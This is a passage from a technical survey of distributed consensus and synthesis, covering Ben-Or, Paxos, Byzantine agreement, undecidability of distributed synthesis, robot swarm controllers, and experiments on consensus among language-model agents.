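For example, three agents, one of which may crash, might start with values of 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Each agent waits for two votes. A and B hear from each other, see a tie and send blanks. C hears from A, sees two 1s and proposes 1. If B and C both receive C's proposal while A receives only the two blanks, B and C then hold 1 and A tosses a coin. If the coin comes up 1, all three agents start the next round with the same value and decide in that round. If it comes up 0, they start the next round with split votes again.

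Bad luck can delay the decision without causing disagreement. Two agents never propose different values in the same round, because a proposal needs votes from a majority, any two majorities share an agent, and each agent votes only once per round. If an agent decides on a value, more than $f$ agents proposed it. Every other agent waits for all but $f$ of the second messages, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts the value. All agents still running then decide on it in the next round.

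Aguilera and Toueg's *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (2012) appeared 29 years after the protocol and gives what they believe is the first full proof that the agents finish. They assume that an adversary sees all messages and past coin tosses and controls the order in which messages arrive. In any two consecutive rounds the agents toss at most $2N$ coins, and whatever the adversary does, some sequence of results lets them finish. Their chance of finishing is therefore at least $2^{-2N}$ in every pair of rounds, so they eventually finish with probability 1.

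That minimum is 1 in 64 for three agents and about 1 in a trillion for twenty. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with group size, though it stays constant if the number of crashes is at most on the order of $\sqrt{N}$.

Aguilera and Toueg prove that using a single coin, which shows every agent the same result, can prevent this protocol from ever reaching a decision. If at least a third of the agents may crash, the adversary can do this with probability at least one half. It sees the result when the first agent tosses, and can then arrange for slower agents to adopt the other value. *A Simple and Efficient Asynchronous Randomized Binary Byzantine Consensus Algorithm* (2020) uses a shared coin whose result stays hidden until enough working agents have taken part in the toss. The algorithm's expected number of rounds is constant, even with Byzantine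 faults in just under a third of the agents.

A protocol that uses coin tosses can at best finish with probability 1. Aspnes notes that if such a protocol finished for every possible sequence of tosses, a designer could replace the coins with one fixed sequence and get a deterministic protocol of the kind the theorem rules out.

Every protocol, randomized or not, needs a majority of the agents to keep working. Suppose two of four agents may crash, and messages between one pair and the other are slow. Each pair must be able to decide alone, because the other two agents may have crashed. If one pair started with 0s and the other with 1s, the pairs decide differently.

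### Delays that eventually settle down

Most networks are fast most of the time and occasionally very slow. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied two timing assumptions between full synchrony and full asynchrony. In one, a limit on delays always holds, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment on.

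A designer who doesn't know the time limit could guess one and treat any agent that exceeds it as crashed. If the guess is too short, working agents may soon treat one another as crashed, and a protocol that relies on the guess no longer guarantees that they agree. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, late messages only cause the agents to try again. An agent asks the others to switch to a value it has found acceptable. It decides on that value only when enough of them have acknowledged the switch that no other value can become acceptable later.

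Under the second assumption, the agents decide within a calculable time after the delays settle, and the delays need to stay within the limit only until the agents have decided. If the delays never settle, the agents may never decide, but they still cannot disagree. If they did disagree, the delays could still settle afterwards, and the protocol would have failed in a case it is proved to handle.

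### Guessing which agents have crashed

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), put the timing assumptions into a separate component. Each agent has a failure detector, which keeps a list of agents it suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong, may differ from one agent to another and may change at any time. If a majority of the agents keep working, consensus is possible with a detector that meets two conditions:

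- After some time, at least one working agent permanently suspects each crashed agent.
- After some time, there is at least one working agent that no working agent suspects.

The detector may suspect all the other working agents forever. The second condition matters because the agents can take turns as coordinator and eventually reach one that nobody abandons too early.

Designers usually build such detectors from time-outs. Every agent regularly sends an "I am alive" message. When an agent's message is late, the others suspect that it has stopped. If the message then arrives, they stop suspecting it and allow more time in future. If the time limit starts at one second and doubles after each mistake, and the true delay never exceeds five seconds, the mistakes stop once the limit reaches eight seconds. If delays keep growing without bound, the mistakes may never stop. No detector can meet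 both conditions in a fully asynchronous system, since it would make consensus possible there.

A faulty detector can prevent a decision, but Chandra and Toueg's protocols never let it cause two different ones.

### Paxos

Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, describes a protocol that separates safety from liveness in the same way. Some agents act as proposers, which suggest values, and others as acceptors, which vote on them. One computer can do both jobs. Every proposal has its own number, and a value is chosen once a majority of acceptors have accepted the same proposal. There are two phases:

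1. A proposer picks a number $n$ and sends it to a majority of the acceptors. An acceptor that has not already responded to a higher number promises to accept nothing numbered below $n$. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
2. If a majority reply, the proposer asks acceptors to accept a value under the number $n$. It must use the value from the highest-numbered proposal in the replies, and may choose freely only if there is none. An acceptor agrees unless it has promised a higher number in the meantime.

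Suppose there are three acceptors, A, B and C. A and B accept proposal 1, for "commit", and the proposer crashes before announcing the result. A second proposer, which would otherwise propose "discard", sends the number 2 to B and C. B reports that it accepted "commit", so the second proposer has to propose "commit" as well.

If instead only A has accepted proposal 1 when B and C promise the number 2, B and C have no accepted proposal to report, and the second proposer may propose "discard". When the late request for "commit" reaches B or C, they refuse it because of their promise, so "commit" can never gain a majority under proposal 1.

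These rules keep the agents safe when messages get lost, duplicated or delayed for any length of time. Acceptors may also crash and restart, provided they save each promise and each acceptance to permanent storage before they reply.

But two proposers can block each other forever. One gets promises for number 1, and the other gets promises for number 2 before the first can finish. The acceptors now ignore proposal 1, so the first proposer returns with number 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. Paxos systems therefore elect one leader to make all the proposals. The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem applies to the election too, so Lamport notes that a reliable election must use randomness or real time, such as time-outs. If two computers act as leader, they may slow each other down, but they cannot get two different values chosen.

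Servers can agree on a list of commands, such as deposits and withdrawals, by running Paxos once for each position in the list. If they start with the same balances and carry out the same commands in the same order, they will end with the same balances, so any of them can take over when another fails.

### When an agent may lie

Paxos relies on acceptors to report correctly what they have accepted. In the first example, if B replied to the second proposer without reporting that it had accepted "commit", that proposer could get B and C to accept "discard", and the group would have chosen both values. Such misreporting is a Byzantine fault, a term that comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

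In their version of the task, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's. To tolerate $B$ Byzantine agents, a group of $N$ agents needs

$$N \ge 3B + 1.$$

This limit has nothing to do with slow messages. It holds even if the agents are synchronous and every message arrives on time.

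With three agents, one liar is too many. Consider what lieutenant 1 sees in two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor, who orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations. In the first, it must obey the loyal commander's order to attack, so it also attacks in the second. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, lieutenant 2 must obey a commander who orders a retreat, whatever lieutenant 1 reports. In the second situation, therefore, lieutenant 1 attacks and lieutenant 2 retreats, although both are loyal. Asking more questions does not help if the traitor's answers remain consistent with its earlier messages.

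The same limit applies to larger groups. If six agents could tolerate two traitors, three agents could each simulate two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two simulated agents, so the three could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already proved the bound in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). According to Lamport, engineers had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them.

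Four agents can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have at least two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision even if the commander sent them different orders. This takes 9 messages. With seven agents and two traitors, the lieutenants must also relay what others relayed to them, and the total rises to 156.

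Digital signatures remove the limit for synchronous agents. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander, and if a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect it by comparing them. Dwork and colleagues prove that when delays are bounded only eventually, a group still needs $3B+1$ agents, even with signatures.

The reason is that a liar can exploit the delay. Suppose agent X starts with 0, agent Z starts with 1, and messages between them are slow. The Byzantine agent Y acts toward X as if it had started with 0 and toward Z as if it had started with 1, and signs all its messages. X cannot wait for Z, which may have crashed, so it decides 0. Z decides 1 for the same reason. The signatures would prove that Y lied, but X and Z compare them only after deciding.

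### Discarding the extreme values

Sensors that measure a temperature, or computers that adjust their clocks, may only need to agree approximately. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) gives a simple rule for such tasks. In each round, every agent sends its number to all the others, discards the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers it has received, and averages a selection of the rest, or all of them if only one agent may lie.

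Suppose three honest agents hold 10, 12 and 20, and a fourth agent sends each of them a different lie.

| Agent's value | Lie it receives | Values left after discarding | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12 | 15 | 12, 15 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 12, 20 | 16 |

The honest agents' values were 10 apart and are now 5 apart. With at least $3B+1$ synchronous agents, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks by at least half every round, so ten rounds reduce a gap of 10 to less than 0.01. With ten agents and one liar, the gap shrinks to an eighth of its size or less each round.

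The new values also stay within the range of the honest ones. A lie above every honest value could remain only if the $B$ values discarded from the top were also lies, which would require $B+1$ liars. A lie inside the honest range can remain, as the 15 did, so a liar can still influence where in that range the group ends up.

A version of the rule works for asynchronous agents if there are more than five times as many agents as liars. It can bring the agents' values as close together as the designer likes, although exact agreement is impossible under the same conditions. Rounding the values cannot guarantee exact agreement. If two agents hold 14.99 and 15.01 and both round to the nearest ten, one gets 10 and the other 20.

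LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, adapted this filter to agents that hear only from their neighbors. Each agent discards the $B$ highest of the received values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $B$. It likewise discards the $B$ lowest of those below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

This local rule can fail even if every agent is honest. Suppose two groups of ten agents, with each agent linked to all the others in its own group and to one agent in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 100. With $B = 1$, every agent discards the single value from the other group as a possible lie, so the agents' values never change. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it in two requires removing at least ten agents. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic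 Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) uses a similar example to show that high connectivity is not enough.

The rule needs the network to be robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbors outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) reports that the filter works if the network is $(2B+1)$-robust and contains at most $B$ Byzantine agents. The filter uses only local information, but robustness depends on every pair of groups, so the designer has to ensure it when laying out the network.

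## Writing programs from a logical specification, and when no general method exists

The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem covers one task, agreement among agents that may crash. To avoid needing a new theorem for every other task, a designer would ideally have a tool that accepts any group goal written in a precise language and either outputs a program for each member or reports that no suitable programs exist. Computer scientists call this problem synthesis. Such a tool would be the most general global-to-local compiler, but it cannot exist when the members have separate information.

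### One formula and two gates

Synthesis was first studied for a single program. In 1957 Alonzo Church asked for a method that turns a logical specification into a circuit that reads an endless stream of inputs and produces an endless stream of outputs. Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* how Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment picks the inputs and the program picks the outputs. The program wins if the whole sequence satisfies the specification, so a winning strategy is a correct program.

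Many designers now write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for this purpose. The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not", including $\Box$ for "always", $\Diamond$ for "now or at some later time" and $\bigcirc$ for "in the next round".

Suppose two controllers operate the gates at either end of a one-lane bridge. In each synchronous round, controller 1 reads whether a driver is pressing its button ($r_1$) and decides whether to open its gate ($g_1$). Controller 2 does the same with $r_2$ and $g_2$. Neither controller sees the other's button or gate. The designer asks for

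$$\Box\,\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2) \;\wedge\; \Box(r_1 \to \Diamond g_1) \;\wedge\; \Box(r_2 \to \Diamond g_2).$$

The formula requires that the gates never be open together (a safety property) and that every button press eventually lead to an open gate (a liveness property). Two simple programs satisfy it. Controller 1 opens its gate in odd rounds and controller 2 in even rounds, and both ignore their buttons. Finkbeiner points out the same shortcut for a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. A designer who doesn't want gates to open when nobody has pressed a button has to add that to the formula.

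Now suppose the designer replaces the two liveness requirements with demands for speed. If a driver is pressing only one of the buttons, that gate must open in the next round:

$$\Box(r_1 \wedge \neg r_2 \to \bigcirc g_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \Box(r_2 \wedge \neg r_1 \to \bigcirc g_2).$$

A single controller connected to both buttons can do this easily, but two controllers connected to one button each cannot. When a driver presses button 1, controller 1 has no information about button 2, so it has to open its gate in case nobody is pressing button 2. Controller 2 has to do the same when a driver presses button 2, so both gates open if drivers press both buttons at once.

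The formula does not specify what each agent can observe. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes how to include such limits with a logic that compares different runs of a system. For the bridge, the extra condition would be that gate 1 behaves identically in any two runs with the same presses of button 1. This puts the whole problem into one formula but does not make it easier, because a tool that could handle every such formula could also solve every distributed synthesis problem.

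### Forcing two processes to write out a computation

The impossibility argument for the gates took a few lines. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, proved that no algorithm can settle the matter for every formula when two processes each receive inputs hidden from the other. ("Process" is the usual word for an agent in this field.)

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it halts. If a designer can translate any machine into a formula that two programs can satisfy only if the machine halts, then a synthesis tool that always gave an answer would be such an algorithm, so no such tool can exist.

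Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, give such a translation. Each process has its own start signal. After receiving it, the process must write out the machine's successive configurations, one symbol at a time. A configuration consists of the tape's contents, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. The formula makes three main demands:

1. Each process starts with the machine's first two configurations, and everything it writes after that has the form of a configuration.
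2. If the processes are writing two configurations side by side, and one is the correct successor of the other, then the next two they write must also be related in this way.
3. Each process must eventually write the symbol for "halted", and must keep coming back to it.

The formula has a fixed length, so it cannot contain a computation of unlimited length. But one step of a Turing machine changes only a few symbols near the head, so a formula can compare two consecutive configurations symbol by symbol as the processes write them.

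Suppose the environment delays the start of process 2 by exactly the time it takes to write configuration 1. Process 2 then writes configuration 1 while process 1 writes configuration 2. When process 2 goes on to write configuration 2, the second demand forces process 1 to write the correct configuration 3. Process 1 cannot detect when process 2 started, so it must write configuration 3 correctly in every run, even when nothing checks it. The same argument applies to process 2. A delay equal to the length of configuration 2 then forces a correct configuration 4, and so on indefinitely.

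The processes must therefore write out the machine's true computation. If the machine halts, the computation is finite, so programs of finite size can produce it. If the machine never halts, the processes can never meet the third demand.

The argument depends on hidden inputs, because a process that saw both start signals could determine which configurations the formula was about to compare and produce invalid output elsewhere. The argument still works if the processes can read each other's outputs. Finkbeiner and Schewe have the environment send each process a private encryption key, and they apply the formula's demands to the decoded text, so each process sees the other's output but cannot decode it.

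### Information forks

Finkbeiner and Schewe also determined exactly which communication networks cause this difficulty. An information fork exists at two processes $p$ and $q$ if the environment can send information to both of them under these conditions:

- The information travels through other processes, or directly, over channels that neither $p$ nor $q$ can read until the last step.
- The last step to $p$ carries something that $q$ cannot read, and the last step to $q$ carries something that $p$ cannot read.

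The programs of $p$ and $q$ must both be unknown. A network has a general synthesis algorithm if and only if it has no information fork. Checking a network of $n$ processes and $v$ variables for forks takes time proportional to $n^2 v$.

The two gate controllers are the simplest fork, since the environment sends each one a signal that the other never sees.

In a pipeline, only the first process receives input from the environment, and each process sends messages only to the next. The third process receives input only from the second, so the second can compute what the third will do. Of any two processes, one has at least as much information as the other, so there is no fork.

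Suppose five processes form a ring in which neighbors send messages both ways, and only process 1 receives input from the environment. Process 1 sends the same messages to processes 2 and 5. Process 2 can pass part of this information to process 3 without process 4 receiving it, and process 5 can pass a different part to process 4 without process 3 receiving it. Processes 3 and 4 therefore form a fork, even though they can exchange messages. In a ring of four, only one process is opposite process 1, so the fork disappears.

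### Removing a fork, and what the answer costs

A designer can remove a fork by sharing an input. If controller 2 at the bridge also received the signal from button 1, it would have all the information controller 1 has and could predict what controller 1 would do. The controllers could then be ordered by how much information they have, as in a pipeline.

The problem also becomes solvable if the designer fixes one member's program in advance. In the ring of five, if process 3's program is already written, only process 4's side of the fork is unknown, and an algorithm can find programs for the other processes or show that none exist. Finkbeiner and Schewe suggest that this should often apply to maintenance, because engineers usually change a few components and leave the rest alone. Showing that no programs exist is also useful, because it means the existing part of the design is already wrong.

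The algorithm ranks the unknown processes by how much information they have about the environment, and merges those that have the same information. It removes messages from less informed processes to better informed ones, because the receiver can already predict them. It then represents all correct joint strategies as an automaton and eliminates the processes one by one, starting with the best informed.

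Even a decidable problem can be far too large to solve, because each additional level of information adds another exponential to the running time. Starting from 3, one exponential gives $2^3 = 8$, two give $2^8 = 256$, and three give $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Synthesizing even a single process from a formula of linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Undecidable problems that people can still solve

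The theorem on agreement shows that a particular task has no solution, whereas Pnueli and Rosner's undecidability theorem shows only that no single method gives the right answer for every formula. A few lines of reasoning were enough to show that the first bridge formula has a solution and the second has none, even though the two controllers form a fork.

A computer can also find suitable finite programs by search whenever they exist. It tries all combinations of programs with one internal state, then all those with two, and so on, and checks each combination against the formula. If no suitable programs exist, the search may run forever, and an observer cannot tell whether it will eventually succeed. Finkbeiner and Schewe note that the computer only needs to enumerate programs for enough processes to remove all the forks, because their algorithm can then handle the rest.

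### Messages that may not arrive

Processes can have different information even if they try to tell each other everything. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, studied two processes that send each other their complete histories in every synchronous round. In each round at least one of the two messages arrives, but a sender does not learn whether its own message did. They proved that synthesis is undecidable here too, even if the processes receive no other inputs. They checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

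Each round has three possible outcomes, so there are $3^r$ possible histories of deliveries after $r$ rounds. The histories form a chain in which neighbors look the same to one of the two processes. Bollig and colleagues write a formula that makes the processes store a counter with value $c$ by marking a fraction $3^{-c}$ of the histories. After four rounds, for example, 9 marked histories out of 81 represent the value 2. If 9 of the 243 histories are marked one round later, the counter has risen to 3. The number is stored only across the whole chain, which is linked because each process must act identically in histories it cannot tell apart. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer.

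The researchers also found that, for any restriction on deliveries that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable if and only if the two processes can solve consensus within a bounded number of rounds, starting from any point in a run. For instance, if messages from process 1 always arrive, both processes can adopt its value after one round, so a general method exists. It is not enough for those messages to always arrive from some unknown moment on, because the processes could still reach consensus, but not within a number of rounds known in advance.

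Acknowledgments make a large difference. Bollig and colleagues recall an earlier result that synthesis is decidable when both processes learn which messages arrived in each round and the number of consecutive rounds without any delivery is bounded.

### The best plan for agents with partial views

Some problems have a general method that is too slow to be practical. One example is decentralized planning, in which several agents act for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Their actions and chance determine what happens, each agent receives only its own observations, and they all share one reward. The designer knows all the probabilities and wants a joint plan with an expected reward of at least $K$. Each agent's part of the plan is a table listing an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive.

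There are finitely many possible plans, so a computer can solve this by trying them all. But an agent with two possible observations at each of ten steps needs a table of 2,046 entries. If it has two possible actions, there are about $10^{616}$ such tables.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents if the horizon is shorter than the number of possible states. This means it is as hard as any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP, and any algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. For one agent with a partial view, exact methods need only exponential time.

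The proof starts with the problem of deciding whether an $n$ by $n$ grid can be filled with given types of tile, subject to rules about which types may be adjacent. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a planning problem for two agents. The environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile. They lose a point if they name different types for the same position, if their positions are adjacent but the types they name may not be, or if either agent names a type other than the prescribed one for the top left corner.

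Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. As in the Turing machine proof, each agent must be consistent everywhere because it cannot tell what the environment is checking. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the positions one bit at a time, but a perfect plan contains a correct tiling of more than a million squares.

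The problem is easier when the agents hardly affect one another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that the complexity drops to NP-complete when each agent's actions and observations concern its own part of the situation and the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

### Small programs and simpler formulas

In bounded synthesis, the designer limits the size of the programs. If each gate controller may have two internal states, there are 64 possible programs for each and 4,096 pairs, including the pair that takes turns. With ten states there are about $10^{23}$ programs per controller, too many to list. Finkbeiner describes how practical tools instead treat each process's program as an unknown in a set of logical constraints and give the constraints to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds nothing, the designer raises the limit, because a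 failure at ten states does not rule out programs with eleven. Researchers are still developing this approach for distributed systems, as in *Bounded Synthesis of Synchronized Distributed Models from Lightweight Specifications* (2025).

Designers can instead restrict the formulas. If a formula consists of one part about button 1 and gate 1 and another about button 2 and gate 2, a tool can synthesize each controller separately, even if there is a fork. The rule that the gates must never be open together connects the two.

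Using fewer operators may not make synthesis decidable. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) proved that synthesis remains undecidable for every network with an information fork, even if the formula contains only one "eventually" and never looks more than one round ahead. In the proof, the environment records whether the processes are writing out the Turing machine's computation correctly, so the formula only has to check that the environment updates this record properly from one round to the next.

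Chatterjee and colleagues consider formulas that combine safety assumptions about the environment with a list of goals, each requiring that something hold always, at least once, or again and again. Removing "next" altogether makes synthesis from these formulas decidable for every network, and the problem is then NEXP-complete. The first bridge formula doesn't use "next", but the demand for speed requires it.

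For a single process, a restricted language called GR(1) has already proved useful. A GR(1) specification requires the program to meet certain guarantees if certain assumptions about the environment hold. In 2007 engineers used GR(1) to synthesize a controller for a standard bus, the shared connection between components on a chip, from four assumptions and eleven guarantees. According to Finkbeiner, the first version handled three components competing for the bus, and later work handled all sixteen.

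### Controllers for robot swarms

In *Automated synthesis of decentralized controllers for robot swarms*, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2019) use a language based on GR(1) to specify where a swarm should go. The user supplies a map divided into regions and writes requirements for the swarm as a whole, such as "part of the swarm must visit region B again and again", and for every robot individually, such as "each robot must keep returning to region E". The robots need not all be in region E at the same time.

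The method avoids the undecidable problem because the map is known and the environment doesn't change, so the robots have no hidden inputs. A computer finds a plan for the whole swarm, then splits it into one program per group and marks the points where groups must wait for each other.

Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2018), in *Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications*, give an example with four regions. The swarm must repeatedly occupy A and B at the same time, with nobody elsewhere. Every robot must also keep visiting C, but there may never be robots in C while others are in A or B. The computer finds this cycle:

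| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Must the groups synchronize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | yes |
| 2 | A | B | yes |
| 3 | D | D | yes |
| 4 | C | C | no |

Synchronizing at D prevents any robot from entering C before the others have left A and B, or from setting off for A or B while others are still in C. Robots may otherwise move at different speeds, and the groups can be any size. Members of a group wait for one another before the next step, so a robot that breaks down permanently could delay its own group and then the rest of the swarm.

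The same team tested the method on twelve small, physical rolling robots, divided into three groups, in a task with seven regions. The robots met the specification without colliding with one another, the walls or an extra robot that a person steered among them. Cameras tracked the robots' positions, so the robots did not have to locate themselves.

In another test, nine wheeled robots moved between two areas through narrow corridors. When one computer calculated collision-free speeds for all nine together, one robot temporarily stopped after 122 seconds, probably because of a network delay or a slipping wheel, and this caused collisions. The calculation had assumed that every robot would carry out its command. When each robot calculated its own speed from the positions of nearby robots, a single failure did not cause collisions. The robots can still block one another, and the team could reduce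 these deadlocks but not rule them out. The logical plan is provably correct, but it assumes that every move between regions succeeds.

A later version lets the swarm respond to events. In *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, by Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit, robots form triangles in three rooms until they detect danger, then surround targets in two other rooms. A computer works out the plan in advance, including the minimum and maximum number of robots for each move, so that no group ends up too small for a later step. Each robot carries a copy of the plan, and before every move the robots decide who goes where through an auction among neighbors. The team demonstrated this with ten robots. All the robots can detect the danger signal, so none has to act on an event that only another robot has seen.

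## Tests of agreement among language-model agents

A synthesized program follows its rules exactly, but a language-model agent receives its local rule as a prompt and may apply it differently each time or not at all. Researchers have therefore tested groups of these agents on classical distributed-computing tasks, often in settings where a few lines of ordinary code would always succeed.

### Agreeing on a number

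In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents ran on the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model. Each started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In every synchronous round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

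If no agent cheats, ordinary code solves this in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number announced. The researchers instead asked each agent to look at what most others were proposing and to propose a value that would help reach consensus. That instruction helps little when all the starting numbers differ.

Of 600 runs without saboteurs, 41.6% succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

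The prompt's wording also affected the success rate. When the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none, the larger model succeeded 59.1% of the time. When the prompt stated that every agent was honest and should be trusted, the model succeeded 75.4% of the time and took about half as many rounds. The 16-point gap is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, rather than between a warning and no mention of malicious agents.

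The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one saboteur made success rare. The saboteurs were weaker than true Byzantine agents because they had to send everyone the same message. With or without saboteurs, most failed runs lost liveness by timing out, and the agents rarely violated safety by agreeing on an invalid number.

### Filtering what the agents read

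Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Each agent saw only the numbers from the previous round. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end, even if no agent had started with it. Some saboteurs pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to split the group. By the $3B+1$ bound, a suitable algorithm exists for 15 honest agents and up to seven saboteurs, but the prompted agents often failed when there were two.

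The researchers then had ordinary code apply the classical filter, discarding the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the rest. Success rose to about 100% over 30 trials per setting. They repeated the test at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, with ten trials for each figure:

| Temperature | No saboteurs, no filter | 2 saboteurs, no filter | 2 saboteurs, filter | 4 saboteurs, no filter | 4 saboteurs, filter |
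|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With ten trials, the percentages are only rough, but the filtered groups did at least as well as the unfiltered ones in every comparison. With six saboteurs, the unfiltered groups failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

A designer rarely knows how many saboteurs there are, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six numbers from each end in groups with zero, two or four saboteurs. Every trial with the filter succeeded, while groups without it succeeded in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials. The improvement with no saboteurs suggests that the filter does more than protect against them. Removing twelve of about fifteen numbers leaves each agent with two or three from the middle, so the agents have much less to disagree about.

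The filter worked even with more saboteurs than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas warn against reading much into this, because their saboteurs proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A cleverer saboteur could propose numbers inside the honest agents' range. On a second network, where not every agent heard from every other, the honest agents did well without the filter, and adding it helped little.

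### Networks in which agents see only their neighbors

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested agents that could exchange messages only with their neighbors, in networks of 4, 8 and 16. The prompt described the task and the number of rounds, and left the agents to work out a method. There were five tasks:

- Consensus: all agents give the same answer, 0 or 1.
- Leader election: exactly one agent answers that it is the leader.
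- Coloring: each agent joins a group that none of its neighbors has joined.
- Matching: neighbors pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbors.
- Vertex cover: some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator at one end and no coordinator is superfluous.

A run counted as solved only if the whole network reached a correct solution. The table lists five of the ten models and the share of runs each solved.

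| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% | 55% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% | 22% | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% | 18% | 8% |

This version of consensus, which looks almost solved, is much easier than agreeing on a number from 0 to 50. The agents had no starting values, so a group whose members all tended to answer 1 would pass without communicating. In transcripts of the harder tasks, some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbors. Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbors told them, including mistakes.

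With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily as networks grew from 20 agents to 100, and it was close to zero on every task at 100. The strict scoring explains some of this drop. If each of 100 agents independently acted correctly 97% of the time, the whole network would succeed in only about 5% of runs. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which spreads pieces of a data set over as many as 100 agents, reports a run in which 49 of 50 agents submitted the same number. In another, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, with 86 agreeing on one.

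### Results with stronger models

The models in these experiments were small or are now old. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, alongside six older open ones. In each game, 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, the other half the reverse, and nobody earned anything without unanimity. The open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 129 of 180. Its results depended heavily on the network, with 30 games in each setting:

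| Network | Agents see neighbors' colors only | Agents can also message neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 28 | 30 |
| Small world, with random shortcuts | 23 | 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four, loosely linked | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol agents mostly adopted the majority color among their neighbors. In a tight group, the neighbors soon agree, and then no agent has a reason to switch. The local majority rule on a ring gets stuck in the same way, and following it more consistently does not help. Messages helped because agents used them to report colors that the recipients could not see, such as a larger blue cluster beyond the next group.

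Size alone did not explain the open models' results. When messages reached every agent in the hub network, agents running a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters agreed in all 30 games, while agents running one with 72 billion never did, because they rarely gave up their preferred color.

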